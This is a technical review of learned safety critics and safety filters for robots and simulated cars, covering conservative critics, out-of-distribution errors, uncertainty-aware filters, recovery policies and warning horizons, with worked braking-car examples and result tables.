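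The method works only if the critics' estimates differ where they are wrong. In a navigation task with rare costs, Wu and colleagues found that even the raised estimate was not above the true cost early in training. If no critic has yet learned about a danger, their estimates may all be near zero.

λ-Reachability uses the lower of two critics in its targets. Chen and colleagues chose this to limit the overestimates that the maximum tends to preserve. The choice is reasonable for a reachability critic, but it pushes the remaining errors towards missed danger.

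*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) builds the caution into the training of a single critic. The training objective raises the estimated failure probability of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the stored data. These effects cancel if the policy chooses the same actions as the data, so the estimate rises mainly for actions that the policy has started to favour but has rarely tried. Underestimating the failure probability of these actions could lead the policy to choose them.

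The critic then filters the policy's actions during training. According to the paper's description of the implementation, the filter samples 100 actions and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none is below the threshold. Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates strongly favours actions whose risk is underestimated, so the critic's extra caution must offset a large bias.

In simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods and performed the tasks as well or better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability of failure that holds with high probability throughout training. But failures still occurred when they set the permitted failure rate to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's large errors early in training, which the proof cannot fully account for.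 The average number of failures fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

### The price in blocked safe actions

Adding a fixed amount to every estimate has the same effect as lowering the veto threshold by that amount. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, adding 0.05 to an exact critic extends the warning from 21 steps to 28 when a violation is certain. It also blocks every action with a value between 0.05 and 0.1, which the designer had meant to allow. Adding slightly more than 0.1 would block every action, including those with no risk.

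More caution does not always reduce violations. Gao and colleagues replaced MICE's targeted extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The policies performed worse, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. In a simulated overtaking task, Li, Kooij and Spaan compared two driving policies that used the same kind of cost critic but explored differently during training. One ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 test runs and the other in none, yet they had 97 and 99 collisions. Each policy came from a single training run, but the example shows that a policy can make much less progress without becoming safer.

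Later methods are designed to be cautious only where it helps. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) sets a minimum estimated cost for unsafe or unfamiliar combinations of state and action, instead of raising every estimate. In *Safe But Not Sorry* (2026), Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues argue that uniform caution can flatten the critic's estimates, so that they no longer show the policy which change of action would reduce the danger. Flattened estimates would also give a filter little basis for choosing between two proposed actions.

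The Uncertain Safety Critic measures how strongly each recorded step could still change the critic, and treats a strong effect as a sign of uncertainty. It gives more weight to caution where uncertainty is high, and doubles that weight if the estimated cost is also above average. After each update, it corrects the most uncertain estimates using similar examples with less uncertain estimates.

In one navigation task, an ordinary safety critic had an error of 0.58 in how its estimated cost changed from place to place around the hazards, measured against the true costs. The error was 1.95 for a conservative critic and 0.10 for the new one. Uniform caution made this error more than three times as large as the ordinary critic's, although the conservative critic had the smallest error in the overall contrast between safe and unsafe areas.

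Bethell and colleagues report that the method reduces safety violations by about 40%. The comparison is with an agent that had no safety constraint, in a task where a simulated car presses buttons among hazards. The average cost per episode fell from 9.50 to 6.01, or 37%, but remained above the task's limit of 5. An ordinary safety critic reduced it slightly more, to 5.96.

Across the six tasks, the new critic's average cost was lower than the ordinary critic's in three, almost the same in two and higher in one. Its reward was higher in five. In the task where its cost was higher (6.32 versus 4.04), its reward was three times as high. The results varied widely between episodes, so the small differences may be due to chance. The new critic's main benefit was therefore better task performance at a broadly similar level of safety. These experiments used the critic to train a policy, so they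 do not show how many safe actions it would block as a filter.

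## What happens in states unlike the training data?

The errors discussed so far arise even in states that the training data cover. A critic also returns a number in out-of-distribution states, which are unlike those in the data, because a neural network computes an output for any input. Training fits the network to recorded states, so the data do little to constrain its output elsewhere, which depends on how the network extrapolates.

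Suppose a reachability critic for the braking car has learned only from speeds of 5 and 10 m/s, at which the car needs 2.5 and 10 metres to stop. If the network extrapolates linearly, it predicts a stopping distance of 25 metres at 20 m/s, but the true distance is 40 metres. For a car travelling at that speed 30 metres from the stop line, the critic returns −5, meaning that the car can stop 5 metres short, but the car will overshoot by 10 metres. The value alone does not show whether the critic extrapolated or learned from thousands of recorded stops.

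Bootstrapping then carries such errors back to familiar states. Suppose that, based on the data, braking in a certain state has a failure-probability value of 0.8. Swerving there is just as dangerous, but no record includes it, and the critic estimates its value as 0.1. If the training target uses the value of the safest next action, it uses this wrong estimate. With γ = 0.9, the state one step earlier gets a value of 0.09 instead of 0.72, and the state before that gets 0.081 instead of 0.648. More records of those earlier states don't help, because every target contains the same error. A robot that is still exploring may eventually try the swerve and correct the estimate, but a critic trained on a fixed dataset can't be corrected this way.

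A world model can introduce the same kind of error. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. The world model predicts that if the car drives into that area, it will jump to a safe place outside. A critic trained on such predictions learns that driving into the area is harmless.

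### How a system leaves its training data

One cause is a change in the world, such as a floor becoming slippery or a camera starting to lag. A state can then look familiar while the same action has a different result. Moving from simulation to hardware can have the same effect, which may partly explain why Chen and colleagues' critics gave less warning on the physical robot.

The policy can also change while the world stays the same. As a task policy improves, it may reach speeds and places that earlier versions never did. The filter causes a similar shift, because each intervention takes the system off the task policy's usual path. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, trained a critic on 2,000 trajectories from an unfiltered task policy. They found errors once a filter was in place and attributed them to this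 shift. New data from the states the system now visits could correct such a critic.

A third problem is that the encoder can discard information the critic needs. A critic that works from camera images usually receives only the encoder's latent state. If the encoder drops the position of an obstacle, a safe state and a dangerous one can have the same latent state. The critic's input then looks just like inputs from training, and more training data won't help unless the encoder changes.

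### Treating disagreement as danger

UNISafe, a filter by Seo and colleagues, tries to detect when the world model's predictions are unreliable. Like Dyna-SAuR, it relies on disagreement between networks. It uses five or ten small networks, separate from the world model, to predict the next latent state. They are trained on the same data from different random initial weights, so they should disagree most where data are missing.

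Each network also predicts how much the outcome varies by chance. UNISafe subtracts this variation from the total spread of the predictions, so that a random event well represented in the training data, such as a coin toss, does not count as unfamiliar. If the remaining disagreement exceeds a threshold, UNISafe labels the predicted transition a failure in the safety signal. The critic then learns through the usual bootstrapped backups to avoid states that lead there, instead of overestimating their safety.

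Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks the scores of held-out examples and picks a cut-off that new examples of the same kind will rarely exceed. This limits how often the filter treats familiar transitions as unfamiliar, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect any particular share of the unfamiliar ones.

In one test, researchers trained the critic on 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden region. It still recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the disagreement threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states, so its ability to detect them depends heavily on how the threshold is calibrated.

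Seo and colleagues then tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results below come from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
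| UNISafe without separating out chance variation | 54% | 18% | 28% | 50.9% |

UNISafe completed more tasks than the ordinary latent filter because it prevented more failures, although it also left more tasks unfinished. The version that also counted chance variation as danger had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. Two methods that made the critic cautious without measuring uncertainty had failure rates of 33% and 41%, so caution alone was no substitute for identifying where the world model was unreliable.

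Seo and colleagues used a physical robot arm to replay 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the ordinary latent filter did. However, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can still be wrong about a transition that their measure classifies as familiar.

### Adapting the threshold to the critic's own errors

ACoFi, the filter by Huriot and colleagues, leaves the critic unchanged and adjusts the veto threshold while the system runs. After each step, it uses the newly observed state to compute the target the critic would have received in training. If the critic gave an action a value of −4 and the target is −3, the critic underestimated the danger by 1. ACoFi counts overestimates as zero error.

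The filter records these gaps and requires a safety margin larger than most of them. It also adjusts the share of gaps the margin must cover, using adaptive conformal inference. In the tests with a simulated car, each gap larger than the margin raised this share by 4 percentage points, and each gap within the margin lowered it by 1 point. The two adjustments balance when 20% of gaps exceed the margin, which was the target error rate. After many large gaps in a short time, the filter hands control to the recovery policy.

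Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the margin will be too small on at most the chosen share of steps. This guarantee concerns the critic's own value for the next state, so it does not limit the number of collisions. The violations the paper counts are also steps on which the critic's value passes the limit.

The simulated car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. With random errors in both speed and steering, ACoFi averaged 2.4 violating steps per run, compared with 3.4 for a fixed threshold. It used the recovery policy on 25.7 of about 600 steps, up from 18.2 with the fixed threshold. The car reached the goal all five times in every run, with or without a filter, so the extra caution did little harm to task performance here.

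In a harder driving task with fixed and movable obstacles, the filters had much larger drawbacks. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the averages below are over 25 runs.

| Method | Violating steps | Steps under recovery policy | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, target error rate 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

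The fixed threshold had already cut the number of goals by about 80%. Adapting the threshold changed the number of goals much less than it changed the number of violating steps.

### A slippery patch that neither signal reveals

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe, ACoFi and an ordinary latent filter all let the car collide with an obstacle, because their safety estimates responded too little to the extra speed.

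UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision. Maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and the rest of the area. All the networks had learned from data in which the car moved at the same speed. If the car always covered 5 metres per step in training, every network predicts about 5 metres even when the car covers 7.5, so the networks agree closely but are all wrong by about 2.5 metres.

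ACoFi's gap stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. The target used to check the critic's estimate depends on the same critic, which had learned from a world model with the wrong speed. If the true value is +1 both before and after a step and the critic returns −4 each time, the gap is zero despite the error. In Cao and Bansal's test, the car was even getting safer as measured by the target, so the filter did not adjust its threshold.

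The example shows how both signals can fail, but not how often. The comparison may also put ACoFi at a disadvantage. Huriot and colleagues trained their critic with the true distance to the nearest obstacle as its safety signal, while Cao and Bansal used a learned classifier for all the filters. The true distance might have revealed the faster approach sooner.

### Measuring the world model's error directly

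In Cao and Bansal's remedy, the encoder turns each new camera image into a latent state, and the filter measures how far this is from the state the world model predicted. This distance rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone.

The filter uses the recorded distances to set a radius by adaptive conformal inference, the same technique as in ACoFi. It then predicts the result of the next proposed action, searches for the highest critic value among all latent states within that radius of the prediction, and applies the usual veto threshold to that value. The radius is small when the model is reliable, so the filter then behaves almost like an ordinary one. Poor predictions enlarge the radius and make the filter intervene earlier, which was enough to steer the car around the obstacle.

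A cap on the radius stops the search from reaching latent states that correspond to nothing physical. Cao and Bansal derive the cap from the prediction errors in a set of calibration runs. At the start of a run, when it has few measurements, the filter sets the radius to the cap and so begins cautiously.

They prove a limit on how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. For a run of T steps, with a probability of at least 1 − c, the share of such steps is no more than

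α + β + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

Here α is the target error rate, λ is the speed of adaptation, and β and c are the tolerances used to set the cap. The simulated robot arm used α = 0.2, λ = 0.05, β = 0.1 and c = 0.05. With these values, the guarantee allows the error to exceed the radius on up to 47% of the steps in a 100-step run and about 32% in a 1,000-step run. This limit never falls below 30%, however long the run is.

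Even on the covered steps, the theorem guarantees only that the true latent state lies within the radius. The critic may still be wrong about the states there, and the recovery policy may be unable to prevent the violation. The uncovered steps may also be the ones just before a collision.

The theorem also assumes that the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs. The cap requires this assumption, although adaptive conformal inference does not. If the world changes so much that every error exceeds the cap, the radius never covers the true state. Cao and Bansal note that the filter's own recovery actions can also break the assumption if the calibration runs contain no such actions. They say that the method gives no formal guarantee of safety and describe it as reactive, meaning that the filter can respond to a slippery zone only after the car has started to slide.

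### Results on robot arms

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, of which 1,286 ended in failure. In conditions like those in training, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to those of the other methods. The researchers then made the model less reliable by changing its time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds, or by delaying its camera images by two or four steps.

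Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying states as unfamiliar and handing control to the recovery policy until the arm stalled. Disagreement among its networks, the signal that had missed the slippery zone, flagged too many states as unfamiliar here. Cao and Bansal suggest that the networks disagreed more often because manipulation is more complex than driving the simulated car.

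Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished than before the changes. After an intervention, the task policy had to resume from a position it had never trained on. They consider this less serious than toppling a vase, which cannot be undone, because the policy can still continue an unfinished task.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a physical arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings with each filter in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, but ACoFi and the ordinary latent filter prevented few. When images were delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many throws as the next best.

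Cao and Bansal think the delayed images still looked familiar, which would explain why UNISafe responded too little. The replays also gave UNISafe an advantage, because the recorded actions continued whatever the filter did, so the arm could not stall as it had in simulation. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but was still fast enough for an arm making 15 decisions a second.

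### Training against plausible disturbances

A filter can also prepare for prediction errors before they happen. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) consider a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, which the robot cannot observe. A critic that averages over the predicted outcomes can rate the motion as safe.

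The LUCID method trains the critic and the recovery policy against an opponent network that alters the world model's predictions to make the outcome as dangerous as possible. This is the game between controller and disturbance used in reachability analysis, except that a latent state has no physical quantity, such as wind strength, that a designer could limit.

LUCID therefore limits the opponent in two ways. The altered prediction must stay close to the original, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and it must avoid latent states unlike those in the training data. Without these limits, the opponent could make the car jump into an obstacle, and the filter would learn to reject almost everything. Seo and Bajcsy use conformal prediction on held-out runs to set both limits. In training, the limits act as penalties, so the opponent can exceed them slightly.

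They tested the method on two simulated cars, one whose steering sometimes reversed at random and one pushed off course by random forces. For both, they could compute the true unsafe states and compare them with the critic's output. The failure rates below come from 1,000 random action sequences, half of which would fail under the worst disturbance.

| Disturbance | Training method | Failures | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
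|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed steering | Average prediction | 11.4% | 13.0% | 0.6% |
| Reversed steering | Worst of 10 samples | 6.1% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Reversed steering | LUCID | 3.8% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| Pushes | Average prediction | 21.8% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Pushes | Worst of 10 samples | 3.4% | 1.7% | 16.2% |
| Pushes | LUCID | 2.1% | 6.6% | 2.3% |

The car had no goal to reach, so the downside of caution appears as false alarms, which are safe states that the critic flagged as unsafe. For pushes, LUCID avoided most of the false alarms that came with using the worst of ten sampled predictions. It also had fewer failures, even though it missed more unsafe states. A better recovery policy probably explains the fewer failures, since the failure rate also depends on what happens after a veto.

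On a physical robot arm, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Seo and Bajcsy then used the disturbances to choose among several actions proposed by the task policy, instead of handing control to a recovery policy. This more cautious choice of actions raised the task success rate from 35% to 70%.

LUCID mainly covers variation that is already in the world model's training data. That data included random disturbances to the simulated cars, and the calibration runs came from the same kind of data. A slippery zone that appears only after training could produce errors outside the calibrated limits. Cao and Bansal's filter could detect these errors when they occur, so the two methods might complement each other.

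### Dangers missing from the latent state

None of these methods helps if the latent state omits the danger. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the ball's position and speed gave no information about it. The encoder learned mainly by predicting its own next output, and that objective did not require it to record where the block was.

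To test what information the encoder kept, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block. The same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state never judged both scenes of a pair correctly. It rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

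A better critic cannot fix this, because it receives almost the same input for both scenes. Mootz and colleagues point out that the limit applies to any safety check based on the latent state and the action, including monitors of the world model's error. If the predicted and observed latent states both omit the block, they can match closely until the ball hits it. The limit also applies to the similarity measure in AnySafe. Agrawal and colleagues found that raw latent states were often not informative enough about failure, so they trained an extra network to bring out the relevant features. Such a network cannot recover information that the encoder discarded.

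Missing information also makes a filter refuse safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measure this by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 40 safe transitions and one dangerous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all 41 to block the dangerous one. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that lie in such mixed cells, so it is also the smallest share that this kind of filter can refuse while accepting no dangerous transition in the data.

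The researchers compared the world model's latent state with two alternatives, one from a world model also trained on safety labels and one from a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The last column covers only episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block dangers accepted | Goals reached |
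|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target overall, but the filter based on the world model accepted about 15% of the dangers caused by the block. Its overall error rate stayed low because most dangers came from the walls. A filter calibrated to a low overall error rate can therefore still often miss one kind of danger.

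The planner reached 72% of the goals both without a filter and with the filter that used a separate safety encoder. That filter cut the share of episodes ending in a wall collision from 37% to 6%, and in a collision with the block from 11% to 1%. The other two filters allowed even fewer wall collisions but often stopped the ball before it reached the goal.

The overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. With 200 groups of latent states instead of 100, it fell to 84–86% for the world model and 37% for the safety encoder. The filters could distinguish states within a group, so the overlap is not a strict lower limit on their refusals. The results come from one maze and one world model, whose two versions came from a single training run. The safety encoder learned only from labels for collisions with walls and blocks, so nothing in its training favored keeping information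 about other dangers.

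## Can the recovery policy still act when the warning comes?

A veto prevents a violation only if the recovery policy can still avoid it. Suppose the system is at the last point from which recovery is possible, and the task policy proposes an ordinary step that would take it past that point. The filter must reject that step, so the critic's effective horizon must extend from this decision to the violation that would follow.

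Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, and chooses an action every tenth of a second. If it drives on for one step, it will be 9 metres away, and even with full braking it will hit the wall 1.37 seconds later at about 3 m/s. The crash comes 1.47 seconds after the decision, during the 15th step, so the filter needs a horizon of at least 15 steps.

With a discount factor γ of 0.85 and a veto threshold of 0.25, the filter can veto only crashes that are at most 8 steps away. An exact critic that assumes full braking after the proposed step assigns a value of 0.85¹⁵, or 0.087, to driving on at 10 metres, so the filter allows it. At 7 metres the crash is 9 steps away and the value is 0.23, still below the threshold. The filter first vetoes driving on at 6 metres, where the value is 0.32, but the car still hits the wall at about 6 m/s. With γ = 0.99, driving on at 10 metres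 has a value of 0.86, so the filter vetoes it and the car stops at the wall with no distance to spare.

The required horizon also depends on how good the recovery policy is. One that brakes at half strength has to start 20 metres from the wall, and the crash then comes 33 steps after the last decision that could have prevented it. A better recovery policy therefore needs less warning from the critic.

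A critic with too short a horizon lets dangerous actions through, whereas a filter that requires evidence of recovery becomes too cautious. Goodall and Belardinelli's shielding method, which uses a learned statistical model, treats a state as recoverable only if the backup controller is likely enough to reach a safe region within N steps. Their safety proof holds for any N, but if N is too small, the filter rejects actions from which the controller would have recovered a little later.

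### Violations during recovery

Thananjeyan and colleagues checked how often Recovery RL's recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. They tested a model-free recovery policy and a model-based one, which plans with a learned model of the system. The last two columns below come from applying the effective-horizon formula to each version's settings, assuming a violation is certain.

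| Task | Recovery active, model-free | Recovery active, model-based | Horizon in steps, model-free | Horizon in steps, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block extraction | 95% | 98% | 4 | 6 |
| Maze | 83% | 86% | 2 | 2 |
| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| Block extraction with a moving arm | 55% | 27% | 6 | 8 |
| Physical robot, from images | 0% | – | 5 | – |

The table leaves out the two simplest navigation tasks, where violations were almost absent and the paper's own table and caption disagree.

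In block extraction, the critic signalled danger before nearly every violation, but the recovery policy did not prevent the violation. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation occurred, so Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic was the bottleneck.

A late warning also counts as a recovery failure. When the car's filter first intervenes at 6 metres, the recovery policy is braking as hard as it can when the car crashes, and the crash is recorded as happening during recovery. A recovery policy that took over at 12 metres and braked too gently would produce the same entry. The percentages therefore cannot separate a short horizon from a weak recovery policy. Separating them would require knowing how many steps were left at each takeover and whether any other policy could have prevented the violation from there.

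A low percentage is also hard to interpret. Suppose 55 of 100 violations happen during recovery, and a better recovery policy prevents 40 of those 55. Then 15 of the remaining 60 violations happen during recovery, so the share falls to 25% even though the critic has not changed. This could explain part of the gap between the two versions in the moving-arm task.

*SafeExplorer* shows recovery itself more clearly because no learned critic triggers it. The recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a region set by the designer. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of these interventions ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves in a plane. The paper describes Ant's recovery policy as weaker, because its training penalised strong corrections and because balancing in three dimensions is harder. At that rate of falls,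 if interventions were independent, there would be a 60% chance of at least one fall in ten interventions. Even so, training on Ant with this method led to 43 times fewer falls than standard learning without recovery.

### Following the critic or planning ahead

Recovery RL's model-free recovery policy learns to choose the action with the lowest critic value, so it inherits the critic's errors. Suppose the critic gives swerving a value of 0.1 when its true value is 0.8, and correctly gives braking 0.3. The recovery policy will then choose swerving, the more dangerous action, even if the filter was right to intervene using the same critic.

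The model-based version predicts several steps ahead and adds the critic's values for those steps to its first estimate. If the states after swerving score 0.8 and 0.9, swerving totals 1.8. If the states after braking score 0.2 and 0.1, braking totals 0.6, and the planner chooses braking despite the error in the first estimate. Planning helps less if the critic is also wrong about the later states, or if the learned model predicts the wrong states.

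For tasks without images, Thananjeyan and colleagues used five neural networks as the model. The planner sampled 400 action sequences, kept the 40 best and sampled again around them, for five rounds. It planned 5 steps ahead in the two simplest navigation tasks and 15 in the maze and the block-extraction tasks.

Both versions clearly beat earlier methods in all the navigation tasks, including the image-based maze. In the two block-extraction tasks, the model-based version also did much better than earlier methods, but the model-free version did not do nearly as well. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for the critic's errors.

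Earlier intervention may also explain some of the model-based version's advantage. Under the settings used, the formula gives the two versions equal horizons in the navigation tasks, but gives the model-based version two more steps of warning in both block-extraction tasks. That is a large difference when the total is only 4 to 8 steps.

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) kept the recovery policy fixed and changed the critic. The recovery policy learned from recordings of a person steering the robot from near failure back to safety, 150 to 200 times per task. Its training favoured low critic values but also kept its actions close to the person's, which limits how much an error in the critic can affect the policy.

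One safety critic estimates both the risk and how much evidence supports that estimate, and the filter starts recovery if the risk is high or there is too little evidence. Compared with an ordinary failure-probability critic, this method reduced unsafe events during training by 30% in a simulated block task and by 13% in a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg. On a physical arm learning to insert a USB plug, the average number of unsafe events per three-hour session fell from 35 to 15, a 57% reduction.

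The recovery policy was the same, so the improvement came from when it took over. On the physical arm, warnings came only slightly earlier, with the normalised detection time falling from 0.28 to 0.26. The share of failing runs that the critic detected rose more, from 58% to 82% in familiar conditions, so the new critic probably helped mainly by catching dangers that the ordinary one missed. The remaining 15 events per session could come from either the critic or the recovery policy, and each method had only three sessions on the robot.

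Another approach is to learn directly whether the system can recover. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) estimates a recoverability value between 0 and 1 for each state. It alternates between estimating this value for the current driving policy and improving the policy's actions where recovery is not yet complete, leaving the original policy unchanged elsewhere. The paper proves that the exact version of this procedure converges to an optimal edited policy, which also achieves the fastest recovery.

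### Recovering without giving up the task

A recovery policy that only brings the system to a halt can prevent violations and still block the task. Banerjee and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by adding a planner to model predictive shielding. Their filter works as follows:

1. It allows the proposed action if the usual rollout with a backup policy, such as full braking, ends in a safe standstill.
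2. If not, a planner searches for a sequence of actions over the next five steps. The backup policy must still be able to stop the system safely from every state along the way.
3. Among these sequences, the planner looks for the one with the highest reward, including an estimate of the reward after the fifth step.
4. The system executes the first action and the process repeats. If the planner finds no acceptable sequence, the backup policy acts.

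The filter avoids late warnings by testing the backup policy before it allows each action. If its model is exact, it intervenes while that policy still works, and Banerjee and colleagues prove that the system then never enters an unsafe state. They also prove a limit on how much reward the planned recovery loses compared with the best possible action. As the search becomes exhaustive, this limit shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps planned.

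Across eight tasks with moving obstacles, the filter intervened 76% less overall than the version that used only the backup policy. The hardest task had two thick, rotating circular walls around the goal, each with a small opening. For an agent that could accelerate in any direction, planning cut interventions from 240 to 24 per episode and raised the final reward from −0.9 to 13.0. Without planning, the backup policy kept pushing the agent back from the first opening, and most runs never got past it.

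Planning took 0.4 seconds per step on average when the filter intervened, in unoptimised code on a single processor core. A car at 10 m/s covers 4 metres in that time. If it could not brake until the planner finished, the last safe decision would come 14 metres from the wall, 19 steps before the crash. Faster code would shorten the delay, but the method also needs a perfect model of a system without randomness.

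### Correcting a policy that imitates people

Some robot policies learn by copying human demonstrations, which may contain no failures or recoveries. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a filter for such policies. They made a visual simulation of the robot's workspace in about 20 minutes from 100 photographs. They then ran the policy about 500 times per task with shifted objects and added noise, and about 40% of these runs failed.

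The safety signal combines three scores: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network changes the scores' weights during the task because the gripper inevitably hides the object when grasping it. A reachability critic learns to predict the worst value the signal will take if the imitation policy continues.

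Because the critic judges the unaided policy, its warning may come well before the point of no return.

After a veto, the filter changes the proposed action in small steps, each in the direction that improves the critic's safety rating fastest. It stops when the rating is back in the safe range or after 10 steps. This works only if the rating improves as the action gets closer to a safe one. Ahmed and Begum therefore limit how abruptly the rating can change. They also train the critic to rate successful actions as safest and other actions as less safe the more they differ from a successful one.

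Good detection alone did not provide such slopes. A classifier with a similar network scored 0.987 out of 1 at separating safe from unsafe states, but 97.4% of its slopes in the unsafe region were almost flat. Only 6.9% of its corrections produced an action that the researchers' reference critic rated as safe. The full method reached 100% on this measure, though it reflects the critic's judgement and not what the robot then did.

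The filter also did well when the robot acted on its corrections. On a physical arm that picked up sweets or placed an object in a bowl, it raised the success rate from 20–25% to 100%, with 50 runs per condition. A true failure rate of up to about 6% could still plausibly produce 50 successes in a row. One of the success rates without the filter, 25%, would mean 12.5 successes in 50 runs, which is not a whole number. The results apply only to objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their usual positions, and Ahmed and Begum report that the critic becomes unreliable beyond that.

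The paper's main text reports that the warning came 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, before failure, but an appendix gives 23 milliseconds. The robot acts every 50 milliseconds, so 410 milliseconds leaves time for several corrections, while 23 may not leave time for one. The high success rate fits the longer figure better.

### Stopping or calling a person

Without a recovery policy for the task, the filter can stop the machine or call a person. Stopping works only if the machine can stop in time and is safe once stationary. The car needs its 15 steps of warning to stop. A robot that freezes mid-stride may fall, and a moving obstacle can hit a stationary machine.

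Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where a recovery policy is hard to learn. They argue that in most tasks the critic predicted most violations, even though the recovery policy did not prevent them. This argument does not apply to their physical robot, where the critic gave no such warning. In the other tasks, it holds only if the warnings came early enough for a person to respond.

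Suppose a person needs 2 seconds to take over the car and then brakes fully. The car covers 20 metres before the braking starts, so the filter has to call the person by the time the car is 30 metres from the wall. If it doesn't, the car crashes 35 steps later. With γ = 0.85 and a threshold of 0.25, the filter calls only at 8 metres, even if its critic accounts for the delay. The car hits the wall 0.8 seconds later, still at full speed. With γ = 0.99, driving on at 30 metres has a value of 0.70, which is above the threshold, so the filter calls in time.

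Even with a high discount factor, a critic warns too late if its values are based on immediate braking. At 30 metres from the wall, it gives driving on a value of 0, because immediate braking would still stop the car. It alerts the person at 10 metres, and the car hits the wall before the person's 2-second delay is over. The critic has to learn from runs that include this delay, or the designer has to add the delay to the safety margin.

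Two seconds is also long compared with the warnings learned critics have given. The 25-step horizon that Ju and colleagues found best for a walking robot lasts half a second, and the longer of TAIL-Safe's two figures is 410 milliseconds. Warnings that short can trigger an automatic correction, but they leave a person almost no time to understand the situation and act. If the machine can stop safely, it should stop first and call the person afterwards, when there is no longer a deadline.

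## Can a learned critic keep up with a planner that looks further ahead?

A planner searches through many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If the task policy is a planner, it may choose an action for its effect a hundred steps later, while the filter evaluates that action using a single number. If the critic is exact, looking further ahead still doesn't let the planner get an unsafe action through the filter.

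### Why an exact critic would be enough

Suppose the critic returns the exact reachability value under the safest possible policy, without discounting. A value of 0 or less then means that the state is recoverable, so some course of action avoids violations forever. If the system starts in a recoverable state, the following reasoning applies at every step:

1. The planner proposes an action. The filter accepts it only if every state it could lead to is recoverable.
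2. If the filter rejects the action, the recovery policy takes the safest action instead. That action leads to a recoverable state, because otherwise the current state would not have been recoverable.
3. In both cases the next state is recoverable, and the same reasoning applies again.

The car travels at 10 m/s and chooses an action every tenth of a second, so each step covers one metre. The filter permits the steps from 12 metres to 11 and from 11 to 10, then rejects the next one, and the car brakes. A planner that looks 1,000 steps ahead may find a better route to the 10-metre line, but it can't cross the line, because looking further ahead doesn't add to the actions the filter permits.

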